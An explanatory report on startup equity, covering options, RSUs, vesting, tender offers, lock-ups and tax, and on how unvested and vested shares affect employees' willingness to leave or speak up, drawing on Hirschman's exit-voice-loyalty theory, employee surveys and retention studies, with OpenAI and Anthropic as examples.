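# Startup equity, share sales and employees' willingness to dissent

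## What do startup employees own, and when can they sell it?

Startup equity is the ownership stake that a young private company gives its staff as part of their pay. It lets a company with little cash compete for skilled people, and gives those people a share in any later success. Employees earn the stake over several years, usually lose the unearned part when they leave, and can sell the rest only at times the company largely controls.

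An employee who believes the company is acting wrongly can leave, object or keep quiet, and the consequences of each choice depend partly on the conditions attached to their equity. The subject drew wide attention in May 2024, when journalists reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to promise not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Dissent here means open disagreement with a company's conduct, whether inside the company or in public. How much equity discourages it depends first on what employees own.

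### Options, stock units and profit units

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. For tax reasons, this price generally has to be at least the share's market value on the day of the grant, as the law firm Goodwin (2023) notes in a guide for employers. If the share's value later rises, the holder can still buy at the exercise price and gain the difference, called the spread. If the value falls below the exercise price, the holder has no reason to use the option.

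Very young companies tend to grant either options or restricted stock, which is shares that the company may buy back if the employee leaves too soon. Goodwin (2023) explains that the shares are still cheap at this stage, so employees risk little money in buying them and can hope for a large rise in price. Once the share price has climbed, a new option costs more to exercise and has less room to grow, so companies often switch to restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares later at no charge. An RSU granted when a share is worth $50 still has value if the price drops to $30, whereas an option with a $50 exercise price does not.

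RSUs create a tax problem at private companies. In the United States, employees owe income tax on the full value of the shares when they receive them. Employees of a listed company can sell some shares the same day to pay the tax, but employees of a private company have no market to sell into. Many private companies therefore attach two conditions to their RSUs: the employee must work there for a set time, and the company must go through a liquidity event, an occasion when holders can turn shares into cash. For these RSUs, the event is usually a stock market listing or a sale of the company. Cooley (2025), another law firm, describes this design as typical of private companies, because it delays delivery and tax until there is money to pay the tax.

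US tax rules allow this delay only if the employee runs a real risk of never receiving the shares, so each award has an expiry date, commonly five or seven years after the grant, according to Goodwin. If the company has neither listed nor found a buyer by then, the employee loses the units, even after working the full required time.

OpenAI long gave investors rights to a share of a subsidiary's profits instead of ordinary stock, and it paid staff in similar rights, called profit participation units, as Sherwood News reported. National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026) describes the units as capped claims on profit and adds that OpenAI did not publish the caps. Job candidates commonly heard that the cap was ten times the starting value, which would limit the payout on a $2 million grant to $20 million. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public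 benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and converted the units into standard equity. It moved to RSUs in January 2026. Anthropic, the rival company that develops the Claude models, has used ordinary options and, increasingly for later hires, RSUs.

### From grant to departure

Vesting is the process by which an employee earns granted equity over time by staying employed. The usual schedule at US startups lasts four years and begins with a one-year cliff, during which nothing vests. A quarter of the grant vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests monthly or quarterly. An employee who resigns or is dismissed normally loses any unvested equity. Pay that an employee forfeits by leaving early is called golden handcuffs.

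An engineer might receive options on 20,000 shares at an exercise price of $10. The share count, schedule and prices below come from examples in SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*, a personal finance guide. To keep the comparison simple, the table uses a share value of $50 no matter when she leaves.

| She leaves after | Options vested | Options lost | Gain lost with them | Cost of exercising vested options | Gain on exercise |
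|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | 20,000 | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 12 months | 5,000 | 15,000 | $600,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| 24 months | 10,000 | 10,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| 48 months | 20,000 | 0 | $0 | $200,000 | $800,000 |

Staying for the last month before the cliff is worth $200,000 to her. After that, the incentive to stay is steadier because each month adds about 417 options, or about $16,700 of gain at these prices.

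Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, calls the one-year cliff a retention device that technology startups have used for decades. Peter Walker heads the data team at Carta, which keeps share records for startups, and wrote the piece after OpenAI dropped its own cliff in December 2025. The jobs site Built In says OpenAI's cliff was six months rather than a year. Either way, new hires there now start earning equity immediately, which removes one reason to stay silent through the first months. Walker doubts that most startups will follow, since few face the same competition for researchers or have shares that are as easy to sell.

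Suppose the engineer leaves after two years with 10,000 vested options. An option is only a right to buy, and most companies give leavers a short time to use it, often 90 days. This limit comes from tax law, under which incentive stock options lose their more favourable treatment if the holder exercises them more than three months after leaving. Some companies allow several years, but leavers who wait longer than three months still lose the tax advantage. If the engineer has only 90 days, she needs $100,000 in that time or her vested options lapse.

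She may owe more in tax than she pays for the shares. If she has nonstatutory options, the ordinary kind, she must count the spread as income in the year she exercises them, according to *Topic no. 427, Stock options*, a summary by the IRS, the US tax authority. Her spread is $400,000, so at an assumed combined tax rate of 40 percent she owes $160,000. With the $100,000 exercise price, she pays $260,000 for shares that she may be unable to sell for years. If the shares then fall to $20 each, she will have paid $260,000 for stock worth $200,000.

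With incentive stock options, she owes no ordinary income tax at exercise, but the alternative minimum tax may still apply. This is a second way of computing a tax bill, which US taxpayers use when it produces the higher figure. It counts the spread, according to the National Center for Employee Ownership's *Stock Options and the Alternative Minimum Tax (AMT)*. In an example from The Tax Adviser, an accountants' journal, a holder who buys 1,000 shares at $20 when they are worth $50 adds $30,000 to her income for this calculation without having received any cash.

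After technology stocks collapsed in 2000, many people who had exercised stock options owed tax on gains that had vanished by the tax deadline. Congress granted relief from the tax on this "phantom income" in 2006 and had to extend it in 2008, according to ThinkAdvisor (2024), a publication for financial advisers.

An engineer with 20,000 RSUs instead of options would have nothing to buy, no 90-day deadline and no tax to pay when she left. Goodwin reports that at most companies, the 10,000 units for which she has met the service requirement would remain in force until they expire, and she would receive the shares if the company listed or was sold before then. Other companies require the holder to still work there when the listing or sale happens. Carta's *Single-trigger vs. double-trigger RSU* calls this a "must be present to win" condition. Under it, someone who resigns a month before a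 listing loses the whole award, however long she has served. Employees who quit in protest stand to lose more because of this condition than because of any vesting schedule, and they stand to lose the most just before a listing, when public criticism might also do the company most harm.

### Ways to sell

Vested equity in a private company is paper wealth, meaning it has a stated value but the owner cannot yet sell it. US securities law restricts resale of the shares because the company has not registered them for public trading. The company's bylaws or grant agreements also commonly forbid any transfer without the board's consent, and they often give the company a right of first refusal, which lets it buy the shares itself on the terms an outsider has offered. An employee who has found a willing buyer may therefore still be unable to sell. Some agreements also let the company cancel vested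 equity or exclude a holder from later sales.

Most employees who sell shares in large private companies do so through a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors or the company buy shares from staff at a set price. The company finds the buyers, agrees the price with them and decides who may sell and how much. It then opens the sale for at least 20 business days, as US rules require, and each eligible person chooses how many shares to offer. The buyers are usually outside investors. In that case, as Under30CEO's *Employee Tender Offer* explains, the company issues no new shares, so the other owners keep their percentages.

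Eligibility rules can stop employees from selling equity they have already earned. Fortune (2025) reported that a sale OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2025 was open only to current and former employees with at least two years at the company. Employees whose RSUs depend on a listing do not yet own any shares to sell. Carta describes how a company can waive the listing condition for part of an award, so that staff receive shares, sell them and pay the tax from the proceeds. If the company waived the condition without a sale, staff would face what Goodwin's *What Primary Mitigation Strategies Exist for Companies with Double-Vest RSUs* (2023) calls a "dry" tax, a bill with no cash to pay it.

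Tender offers used to be rare and limited to late-stage startups. Nasdaq Private Market (2026), which runs them for other companies, handled nearly $15 billion in 2025, up from about $3 billion in 2023. These figures cover only one firm, and a few very large clients could account for much of the rise. The firm's release also promotes its service, but its explanation for the growth is plausible and matches Fortune's: companies competing for staff use tender offers to keep employees who might otherwise leave for an employer whose shares they can sell.

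A stock market listing, or initial public offering, gives the shares a public price and a daily market, but staff can rarely sell everything at once. Before the listing, insiders agree to a lock-up with the banks managing it, a period during which they can sell only some of their shares or none. *Initial Public Offerings*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says that most lock-ups last 180 days. They are meant to keep a flood of insiders' shares from pushing down the price of a newly listed stock. Prominent technology listings increasingly set different periods for different holders, according to legal guidance on Mondaq. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 went further and released insiders' shares in many stages, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

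A lock-up can also leave employees once again owing tax on shares they cannot yet sell, because an RSU whose second condition is a listing can produce taxable income before the lock-up ends. Companies deal with this by withholding some of the shares to cover the tax, or by delivering the shares later. Goodwin says the usual deadline for delivery is 15 March of the year after the units vest.

After the lock-up ends, insider trading law still applies. Employees often know things about results or products that the public does not, and they may not trade on such material nonpublic information. Most listed companies therefore bar staff from trading for part of every quarter. Under Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000, an employee who has no such information can write a binding plan that fixes the amounts, prices and dates of future sales. The planned sales can go ahead even if she later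 learns such information, and the plan serves as a defence against a charge of insider trading.

The SEC tightened the conditions for these plans in December 2022. Ordinary employees must now wait 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale. Directors and officers must wait 90 days or until two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. The SEC's fact sheet *Rule 10b5-1* also lists restrictions on overlapping plans and a limit of one single-trade plan in any 12 months. Companies have mostly reserved these plans for senior people, but Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that Anthropic will require most of its staff to use them.

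Under the rule, someone who discovers misconduct at a listed company may not sell her shares until the news is public if the discovery is important enough to move the share price, unless she had already adopted a plan to sell. She then has to keep shares whose value her own disclosure could reduce.

### Why growth raises the stakes

Vesting schedules are set in numbers of shares, so the money an employee would lose by leaving grows as the company's value rises. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, held a tender offer at a valuation of $6.6 billion in September 2025 and another at $22 billion a year later, according to Under30CEO. A hypothetical employee who joined at the first valuation with $300,000 of RSUs on the usual schedule would have held about $1 million of them at the second, ignoring dilution from new shares. A quarter would have met the time condition. The unvested remainder would be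 worth about $750,000, two and a half times the original grant, so she would have more to lose by leaving after a year than on the day she joined.

Employees are also waiting longer for cash. The Business Times' *Anthropic plans employee tender offer at US$350 billion valuation* links the popularity of employee share sales to more large startups staying private longer. Staff at these companies can spend most of a career there with paper wealth as their main asset, and they depend on the company to hold a sale. A long wait also brings older RSUs close to expiry. Goodwin wrote its guides in early 2023 because many awards were about to expire while companies were finding it harder to raise money or go public.

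Growth also divides early employees from later ones. An early hire holds options with a very low exercise price, or a large number of units, and has had years to vest them. Someone who joins later at a high valuation gets far fewer shares for the same stated value and profits only from further growth. The shares of OpenAI's earliest holders rose more than a hundredfold in value in seven years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. *How Startup Equity Works* (GTMnow, 2026) put Anthropic's headcount at about 940 at the end of 2024 and roughly 5,300 by the end of September 2026. More than four in five employees had therefore joined within those 21 months, and on a standard four-year vesting schedule none of them would have vested half of a first grant by the listing.

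The same newsletter reports estimates of what staff held when trading began: about 5,100 people had more than $1 million on paper, some 2,800 had around $10 million, and roughly 600 people other than the founders had close to $100 million each. Such estimates vary, according to the newsletter, and they are too rough for fine comparisons, but they describe colleagues in very different positions. A person with $100 million in vested shares can leave, give up their unvested shares and still be rich, while a recent hire whose $1 million is mostly unvested would lose most of it by leaving.

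## What should equity do to exit, voice and loyalty?

A rich early employee and a recent hire with mostly unvested shares would lose very different amounts by leaving. How much they would lose should also affect whether they object while they stay. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book on how people respond when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse.

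### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman identified two active responses to decline. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes supplier or an employee resigns. Voice means objecting in order to change things, whether through a complaint, a proposal or a protest. He came to the distinction through Nigeria's railways, which performed badly for years despite competition from trucks. In his account, and contrary to what economists would expect, this competition reduced the pressure on the railways to improve, because the customers most likely to complain switched to trucks and the state covered the railways' losses.

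Managers learn less from exit than from voice. When several engineers resign, managers can see that something is wrong, but most leavers have no interest in explaining what. An engineer who objects to a decision explains why. But voice is harder than exit because it takes time, managers may punish it, and one person rarely achieves much unless colleagues join in. If the objection succeeds, colleagues who said nothing benefit as much as those who took the risk, so each employee has a reason to let someone else object.

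Exit can weaken voice, because the people with the best alternatives are often those whose objections would count most. In one of Hirschman's examples, the parents who would press hardest to reform a failing public school may also be the ones who can afford a private school. Once they move their children, the head teacher has fewer critics to answer. A company loses similar pressure when a senior researcher with several job offers resigns instead of arguing.

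Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that makes people reluctant to leave even when they have somewhere better to go. It delays exit, which leaves time for voice. A loyal employee who dislikes a decision has a strong motive to get it reversed, because she wants to stay. Hirschman did not mean blind faith, and he thought loyal members had the most influence when managers believed they would eventually leave.

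Golden handcuffs also keep people in place, even those who feel no attachment to the company. Hirschman dealt separately with organisations that can impose a high penalty for exit, among them families, nations and some political parties. Their unhappy members have only voice to fall back on. But the penalty also protects the organisation against the threat of exit, which he counted among members' strongest means of influence. If the penalty is severe, members may not even threaten to leave, for fear that doing so will trigger it.

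He also saw that leaving gives little relief from a public harm. A customer who dislikes a car can buy another brand, but an employee who resigns because her company's product endangers the public still lives with the danger. She may therefore combine exit with voice by resigning in protest and criticising the company from outside. A company can block that criticism with a non-disparagement agreement, in which she promises not to criticise it, even truthfully.

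### Does being unable to leave make people speak up?

Hirschman's reasoning suggests that unvested equity has two opposing effects on voice. Employees who cannot afford to leave should object more, since they have no other way to improve their situation. But their objections should have less influence, because managers know these employees will stay anyway. Political scientists have since used formal models of citizens and governments to try to determine which effect is stronger.

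Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) argue in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* that protest achieves nothing unless the protester can leave. In their model, a government takes something from a citizen, who then leaves, protests or puts up with it. The government gives it back only if it needs the citizen to stay and the citizen would rather leave than accept the loss. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, without the family needing to complain, because it could have moved its money abroad.

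The same logic applies at a startup. Suppose an engineer would give up $100,000 to have a cancelled safety test restored (all figures are invented). If resigning would cost her $600,000 in unvested equity, her managers can ignore a threat to quit. If a rival offers to replace all but $50,000 of it, the threat becomes credible, and her managers will take it seriously if the company needs her.

In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach assumes that members give something up whether they use exit or voice, and reaches a compatible result. Members who organise to use voice win a share of what the organisation gains by preventing their exit. If nobody could leave anyway, there is no such gain to share.

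Schoppa (2022), in *Taking Voice Seriously*, objects that these models leave out much of what makes voice work. They assume that people have already organised, that rulers know how their policies affect everyone, and that one side can gain only what the other loses. If rulers lack information, even early signs of protest can change their minds by showing them that they have gone too far. People who cannot exit are also more likely to organise. Schoppa borrows the example of a dictator who considers raising the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or find a cheaper supplier, so such a large increase could turn scattered resentment into revolt.

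On this view, members get the best response when leaving is either very easy or almost impossible. Across a wide range in between, neither leaving nor speaking up seems worth the trouble, so people do neither. Schoppa derives this curve from theory, not data, but it describes many startup employees rather well. They can leave, but at a financial cost that usually falls each month as more of their shares vest. Unlike the dictator's subjects, someone who expects to be fully vested in 18 months can choose to keep quiet until then.

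A more basic difference between employees and citizens is that a government seldom expels people for complaining about the price of water, whereas most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff at any time and for almost any reason. An employee who objects may therefore be dismissed and lose the same unvested shares as one who resigns. Making it harder to leave can encourage people to speak up only if they expect to keep their place afterwards. For an employee who doubts that, a large unvested grant is a reason not to object as well as a reason not to resign. This deterrent should be weakest for ordinary suggestions, which rarely get anyone dismissed, and strongest for accusations that managers would see as hostile.

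### People with a lot invested in their jobs

Hirschman's two responses leave out employees who stay, say nothing and stop trying. Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988) called this neglect in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, and included working slowly, arriving late and calling in sick without being ill. Hirschman used loyalty to mean an attachment, but they used it to mean supporting the company and waiting patiently for things to improve. One item on their loyalty scale reads "Employees shouldn't criticize this company", so someone who scores high on the scale may simply be silent.

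They expected these responses to depend on how satisfied people had been before a problem arose, how good their alternatives were, and how much they had invested in the job. Investment meant anything people would lose, or that would lose value, if they left, such as seniority, training of no use elsewhere, friends at work and unvested retirement money. Unvested equity fits the definition. People with more invested should be more inclined to voice and patience, and less inclined to exit and neglect. Good alternatives should encourage both exit and voice, because people can fall back on them if an objection goes badly.

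In the first of three tests, 128 students read about a worker whose office manager had interfered with a report. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely they would be to respond in various ways. The worker had been there for either two months or two years, depending on the version. The longer service lowered the average exit score from 4.29 to 3.80 and raised the patience score from 4.09 to 4.67. The voice score rose only from 6.36 to 6.60, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

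The researchers then surveyed 473 real employees by post, all union members at a large communications company. The table shows how strongly each factor was associated with each response after the researchers accounted for the other factors. A positive number means more of the response, and an asterisk marks results unlikely to be due to chance.

| | Exit | Voice | Patience | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
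| Satisfaction with the job | −0.43* | −0.07 | 0.33* | −0.11* |
| Investment in the job | −0.12* | 0.16* | 0.05 | −0.12* |
| Quality of alternatives | 0.23* | 0.28* | −0.04 | −0.05 |

In the last test, 80 students decoded reports in a mock newsroom while a supervisor's comments grew steadily harsher. Half had received training useful only for that task, which counted as the larger investment, and half had received general training. At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send to the supervisor. Of the 40 with specific training, 22 chose to suggest changes or carry on patiently, compared with 14 of the 40 with general training. Only part of this gap came from the memo suggesting changes, which 13 students with specific training and 10 with general training chose.

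Investment seems to encourage voice, but not by much. In the survey, all three factors together explained about 8 percent of the variation in voice. The effect of investment was stronger among people who liked their jobs, although in the survey that difference could have been chance. Good alternatives raised self-reported voice by more than investment did in all three studies, which fits the view that people speak more freely when they could leave. Unvested equity adds to what an employee has invested, but it also makes most outside offers look worse by comparison, so its overall effect on voice could go either way.

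The voice in these studies was also mostly mild. Rusbult and colleagues asked about discussing problems with a manager or pushing a useful idea, and only one of the five survey items was about willingness to blow the whistle. The respondents also had a union that could take up their complaints, which few startup employees have. Rusbult and Lowery's *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues* found the same pattern in a 1979 survey of US federal employees, who are also harder to dismiss than most private staff. Speaking up was unusually safe for people in both surveys, so neither is much of a guide to what someone with $1 million of unvested shares and no job protection would do.

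The kind of attachment matters too. In *What Kind of Voice Do Loyal Employees Use?*, Luchak (2003) surveyed staff at a large Canadian utility and separated those who felt an emotional bond with it from those who stayed because of what they would lose by leaving. Both groups were less likely to leave, but the first more often raised matters directly, while the second made more use of representatives, such as a union. Golden handcuffs create the second kind of attachment, so they may keep employees who would prefer to speak through a representative at companies where they have none.

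Even the link between emotional loyalty and voice is uncertain. *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) studied 499 restaurant managers and found that emotional commitment did not directly predict whether they spoke up, but that speaking up was related to their intention to leave. A company may therefore hear little from people who have decided to go and are only waiting for a date.

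Golden handcuffs could produce employees who stay but neglect their work, which people in Silicon Valley call "rest and vest". Rusbult and colleagues left open whether pay designed to prevent exit also prevents neglect. Their theory implies that it should, since people with more invested neglected their work less. But people usually value years of service and friends at work for their own sake, while an employee who stays only for the next vesting date may value nothing about the job except the shares.

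### How shares discourage dissent

Equity can keep employees quiet because they fear a loss, because they share an interest in the share price, or because they judge evidence by what they would like to be true, which is called motivated reasoning. These causes often operate together, but they respond to different remedies.

An employee with a fear of loss is afraid of what the company might do to her. It might dismiss her, so that her unvested shares lapse, or keep her out of a tender offer. It might also use a forfeiture term, which takes away equity for stated conduct or for refusing to sign a document. She knows what she thinks but decides that saying it is too dangerous. Anonymous reporting or a reliable ban on retaliation would reduce the danger. Her beliefs matter as much as the law does, because a term that no court would enforce can still silence people who expect the company to use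 it or who cannot risk finding out.

Owning shares would discourage an employee from disclosing a problem publicly even at a company that never retaliated. If her disclosure lowers the share price, she loses money along with every other holder, even if she stays anonymous. But a fault that the company repairs early may never hurt the price, so her shares give her a reason to raise it with managers rather than take it to a journalist. Shares may also carry votes or rights to information, which can give employees more say.

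An employee's incentive to speak up depends largely on when she can sell her shares. If a tender offer closes next month, she gains from any problem staying hidden until then. If she must hold her shares for another five years, the problem will probably come out while she still owns them, so she has more to gain from having it fixed now. The prospect of an early sale can therefore discourage dissent in the weeks before it, even if the cash makes dissent easier afterwards.

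Motivated reasoning acts earlier than either of these, by affecting whether the employee recognises a problem. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, models a group working on a joint project whose members all receive the same news about it. When the news is bad, each member can accept it or play it down. Playing it down preserves the pleasure of looking forward to success but risks wasting effort on a failing project.

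What each person does depends on the others. In Bénabou's model, a member's payoff is the value of the project multiplied by a weighted average of her own effort and her colleagues' effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her own effort has a weight of 20 percent and theirs 80 percent, and that the project has gone so wrong that its value is −10. If she faces the facts and stops work, she loses nothing as long as her colleagues stop too. If they carry on at full effort, she still loses 8. The truth is then much more painful to admit, so she has a stronger motive to join them in denying it.

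Bénabou calls this Mutually Assured Delusion. It takes hold when other people's denial does harm. If their misplaced effort still benefits an employee, she can accept bad news more easily, and denial tends to die out. When leaders' decisions affect staff more than staff's decisions affect leaders, staff tend to adopt their leaders' view, whether realistic or deluded.

One version of Bénabou's model covers markets in assets that are hard to sell, and his examples include startup firms. People who admit that the outlook has worsened must also admit a loss on everything they already hold, which gives them a motive to deny it. Paper wealth gives employees the same motive, and an employee who has sold half her shares has less to gain from believing that all is well. Hirschman similarly suspected that members who give up a lot to join an organisation would overlook its decline at first, then protest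 all the harder once they could no longer deny it.

Experiments support the idea that financial stakes can bias judgement. Mayraz (2011), as summarised by Bénabou, assigned people to be future buyers or sellers and paid them for accurate price forecasts, but the forecasts still varied with whether the forecaster stood to gain from a high or a low price. Outside the laboratory, Cheng and colleagues (2012) found that managers in the mortgage securities business were more likely to put their own money into a house at the peak of the US housing bubble, and slower to sell as prices fell, than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. This suggests that the managers believed what they told investors, although optimists about housing may also have been more likely to choose that career.

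Both studies concern beliefs about prices, not about whether a company is behaving wrongly, and the effect may be weaker when the facts are plain. But many disputes inside companies are about forecasts, such as how likely a product is to cause harm, which leave plenty of room for wishful thinking. A ban on retaliation wouldn't prompt dissent from an employee who honestly sees no problem. Bénabou proposes protecting dissent in advance, because once the bad news arrives, everyone may prefer to silence whoever brings it.

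### The expected cost of speaking up

A simple sum covers the financial side of fear of loss and of the shared interest in the price. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, and an employee who considers dissent can add up three of them:

- the chance of dismissal × the unvested equity that her next employer would not replace
- the chance of losing her vested shares × their value
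- the chance of a fall in the share price × the size of the fall × the value of her vested shares

In this invented example, an employee has $1.2 million of unvested equity and $2 million of vested shares. A new employer would replace half the unvested equity, so dismissal would cost her $600,000, and she puts the chance of dismissal at 25 percent. She sees a 5 percent chance that the company will find a way to take her vested shares and a 10 percent chance that her disclosure will lower the share price by 3 percent. Researchers have measured falls of about that size after public whistleblowing at listed companies. The table compares her position before and after a tender offer, assuming she sells at full value, pays no tax and cannot be made to return the money.

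| Source of the cost | Keeps all vested shares | Sells half | Sells all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Loss of vested shares | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Fall in the share price | $6,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| Expected cost of dissent | $256,000 | $203,000 | $150,000 |

Selling all her vested shares saves her $106,000, about two-fifths of the cost of dissent. The rest comes from unvested equity, which she can't sell in a tender offer. A rival employer that offered to replace all of that equity would save her $150,000. For someone in her position, competition between employers reduces the financial cost of dissent more than a chance to sell shares does.

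The fall in the share price hardly matters to her. Counting her unvested shares would add at most another $3,600 to her expected loss. The fall matters more to the staff as a group. If 1,000 colleagues each held $2 million of vested shares, her disclosure would cost them an expected $6 million in total, and they might tell her they disapprove. Much of the pressure from a shared interest in the price may therefore come from colleagues.

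She could also wait. If her unvested shares vest evenly over two years and she receives no new grants, each month she waits lowers the expected cost of dismissal by $6,250 and raises the costs attached to her vested shares by $2,650, a net reduction of $3,600. After two years the total would be $169,600, and it would fall to zero if she could then sell everything. Equity may thus delay dissent more often than it prevents it. Late dissent does little good if the harm has already occurred, and companies can prolong the delay by making new grants before the old ones have fully vested.

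Growth raises the cost to her of speaking up. If the company's value doubles and the probabilities stay the same, every dollar amount in the table doubles, and that cost becomes $512,000.

Joining with others could greatly lower the cost, because a company that can dismiss one critic may be unable to do without 300 employees. If many colleagues signed the same letter and her chance of dismissal fell from 25 percent to 2 percent, that part of the cost would drop from $150,000 to $12,000. Each employee would still prefer the others to sign first. Hirschman later wrote that people must be able to talk among themselves before they can organise a complaint to management, so conversations between colleagues matter even when no manager hears them.

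Someone who has already left has lost her unvested shares and can no longer be dismissed. Suppose the company asks her to sign a release giving up her legal claims against it, and this release also contains a promise not to criticise the company. She refuses, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she will lose her $2 million of vested shares as a result. Her expected loss is $1 million, almost four times what dissent would have cost her as an employee who had sold no shares.

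Selling would help her far more than it helps an employee. If she had sold all her vested shares before she left, the same refusal would put nothing at risk, so the sale would have been worth an expected $1 million to her. Whether a tender offer lowers the financial cost of dissent depends heavily on the company's power over vested equity. Under a strong forfeiture term, a sale can remove almost all of a leaver's financial risk, which also gives the company a reason to decide carefully who may take part.

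### What the sum leaves out

Dismissal can cost an employee future pay as well as shares. A known critic may spend months out of work or find that other companies in the industry will not hire her. If our employee would earn $100,000 a year less for five years after a dismissal, a 25 percent chance of that adds $125,000 to her expected cost, nearly as much as the lost equity. Selling shares does not reduce the expected loss of pay, although the money would help her live through it.

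The sum also treats a 50 percent chance of losing $2 million as no worse than a certain loss of $1 million. Most people would find the gamble worse, especially if the shares are nearly all they own. Economists often model this aversion to risk by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, however rich she already is. Under that assumption, a leaver with $2 million of shares and $100,000 in savings would pay about $1.64 million to avoid the gamble. If she had $2 million in savings instead, she would pay about $1.17 million, because the extra cash would make losing the shares easier to bear.

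Cash in hand also pays for rent, a lawyer and the time to find another job. Rusbult and colleagues counted having enough savings to last through a job search as part of a person's alternatives. In their survey, people with good alternatives tended to use voice more, though the effect of savings was not reported separately. They also tended more towards exit, so a tender offer might just help unhappy employees to leave. If those who leave are the ones most willing to object, and they say nothing afterwards, the company could face less dissent after the sale.

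Finally, the sum includes only the costs of speaking up. If our employee thought she had a 10 percent chance of changing anything, she would need to value the change at more than $2.56 million to justify a cost of $256,000. Few people would object to anything on those terms. Hirschman argued in later work that people often join a protest because they find taking part worthwhile in itself, whatever its chance of success. An employee who feels this way may speak up at a cost that would silence someone who weighed only the money against the likely result, though she is still more likely to do so if it would cost her $150,000 than if it would cost $1 million.

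## Does equity keep people from leaving?

The financial cost of dissent matters only if employees respond to it. Economists have mostly tested this by studying resignations, because employment records show when people leave but not whether they object first. Their studies suggest that unvested equity keeps people from leaving, though often only until it vests.

### Why companies give options to ordinary staff

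Most employees, unlike a chief executive, cannot move their company's share price. In an example from Stanford GSB (2001), a business school publication, a new MBA graduate at a multibillion-dollar company creates $1 million of value for shareholders but might gain less than a dollar through his stock options. Options also expose him to the risk that the shares will fall for reasons outside his control, so he may value them at less than they cost the company.

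Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested whether companies use options to motivate staff, to attract optimists or to keep people from leaving. For motivation, they began with a standard formula for the share of a company that an employee should own:

b = v² / (v² + φcσ²)

Here b is her share, v is the value that a unit of her effort adds, φ is how much she dislikes risk, c is how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome to her, and σ² is how much the company's value varies through luck. The more the company's value varies through luck, the smaller her share should be, because she would carry more risk unrelated to her work. But among 798 listed US companies, those with more volatile share prices were more likely to give options widely. A company whose monthly volatility was 10 percentage points higher was 13 percentage points more likely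 to have a broad option plan.

The two economists also used a survey of companies with broad plans in 2000 to calculate how productive middle managers' extra effort would have to be for each actual grant to make sense as motivation. At one company with over 10,000 employees, the options would have to prompt a manager to add $63,500 of value a year through effort that was as bad for him as losing about two cents. The risk he carried would meanwhile be as bad for him as losing $22,600 a year. If so little effort added so much value, the company could surely find a better way to reward it.

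Employees' optimism about the share price explained the grants better. At 205 of 216 companies, a fairly risk-tolerant employee who expected the shares to rise 25 percent a year would prefer the actual package to an all-cash package that cost the employer the same. Companies that pay in options may therefore recruit people who already believe in the company and who may be slower to recognise misconduct.

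Paul Oyer set out the argument about retention in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?* (2004). Changing everyone's pay whenever the job market moves is costly. Promising each employee $100,000 in cash for staying might not be enough if rivals started to pay much more. Options tend to gain value in the same booms that bring rival offers. In a slump they lose value, so total pay falls without a cut in salaries.

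Oyer and Schaefer estimated how much a middle manager would forfeit by leaving a year after a grant. At the median company, where the salary was $90,000, a manager would forfeit about $71,000 after good news for the industry and $15,600 after bad news. Retention could justify the grants at 134 of the 216 companies even if managers were cheap to replace. That result assumes that managers tolerate risk fairly well and that their market pay can move by thousands of dollars within a year. If they dislike risk more, replacing a manager would have to cost the median company about $33,000 for retention to justify the grant.

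So employees tend to have the most to lose by leaving when they also have the most job offers. This evidence shows only that the grants are about the right size to retain people. Other researchers have used records of departures to test whether the grants do retain them.

### Do grants prevent departures or delay them?

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, studied turnover at US companies that had made large option grants to a broad group of staff. Such options typically vest within three years. In the year of the grant and the two years after it, departures fell by about 2 percent of the workforce a year. In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, departures rose, reversing 87 percent of the earlier fall.

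The table applies these estimates to a company that has 1,000 employees, would otherwise lose 200 of them each year, and replaces everyone who leaves.

| Year | Leavers without the grant | Leavers with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 180 |
| 2 | 200 | 180 |
| 3 | 200 | 180 |
| 4 | 200 | 252 |
| Total | 800 | 792 |

Over four years the grant prevents only eight departures. The true number may be lower, because some companies made another large grant that kept people who would otherwise have left in the fourth year. In the abstract of their journal article, Aldatmaz and colleagues say the later rise in departures equals the earlier fall.

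The effect is substantial while it lasts. If half the staff hold options and the whole change comes from them, the share of them who leave each year falls from 20 percent to 16 percent.

Companies might make large option grants at times when fewer people would have left anyway. To account for this, Aldatmaz and colleagues looked at how the stock market performed after each grant. Departures fell only where the market had done well, which is when unvested options are worth keeping. A strong market also tends to bring more job offers, which should have increased departures, so the options themselves are the most likely reason fewer people left.

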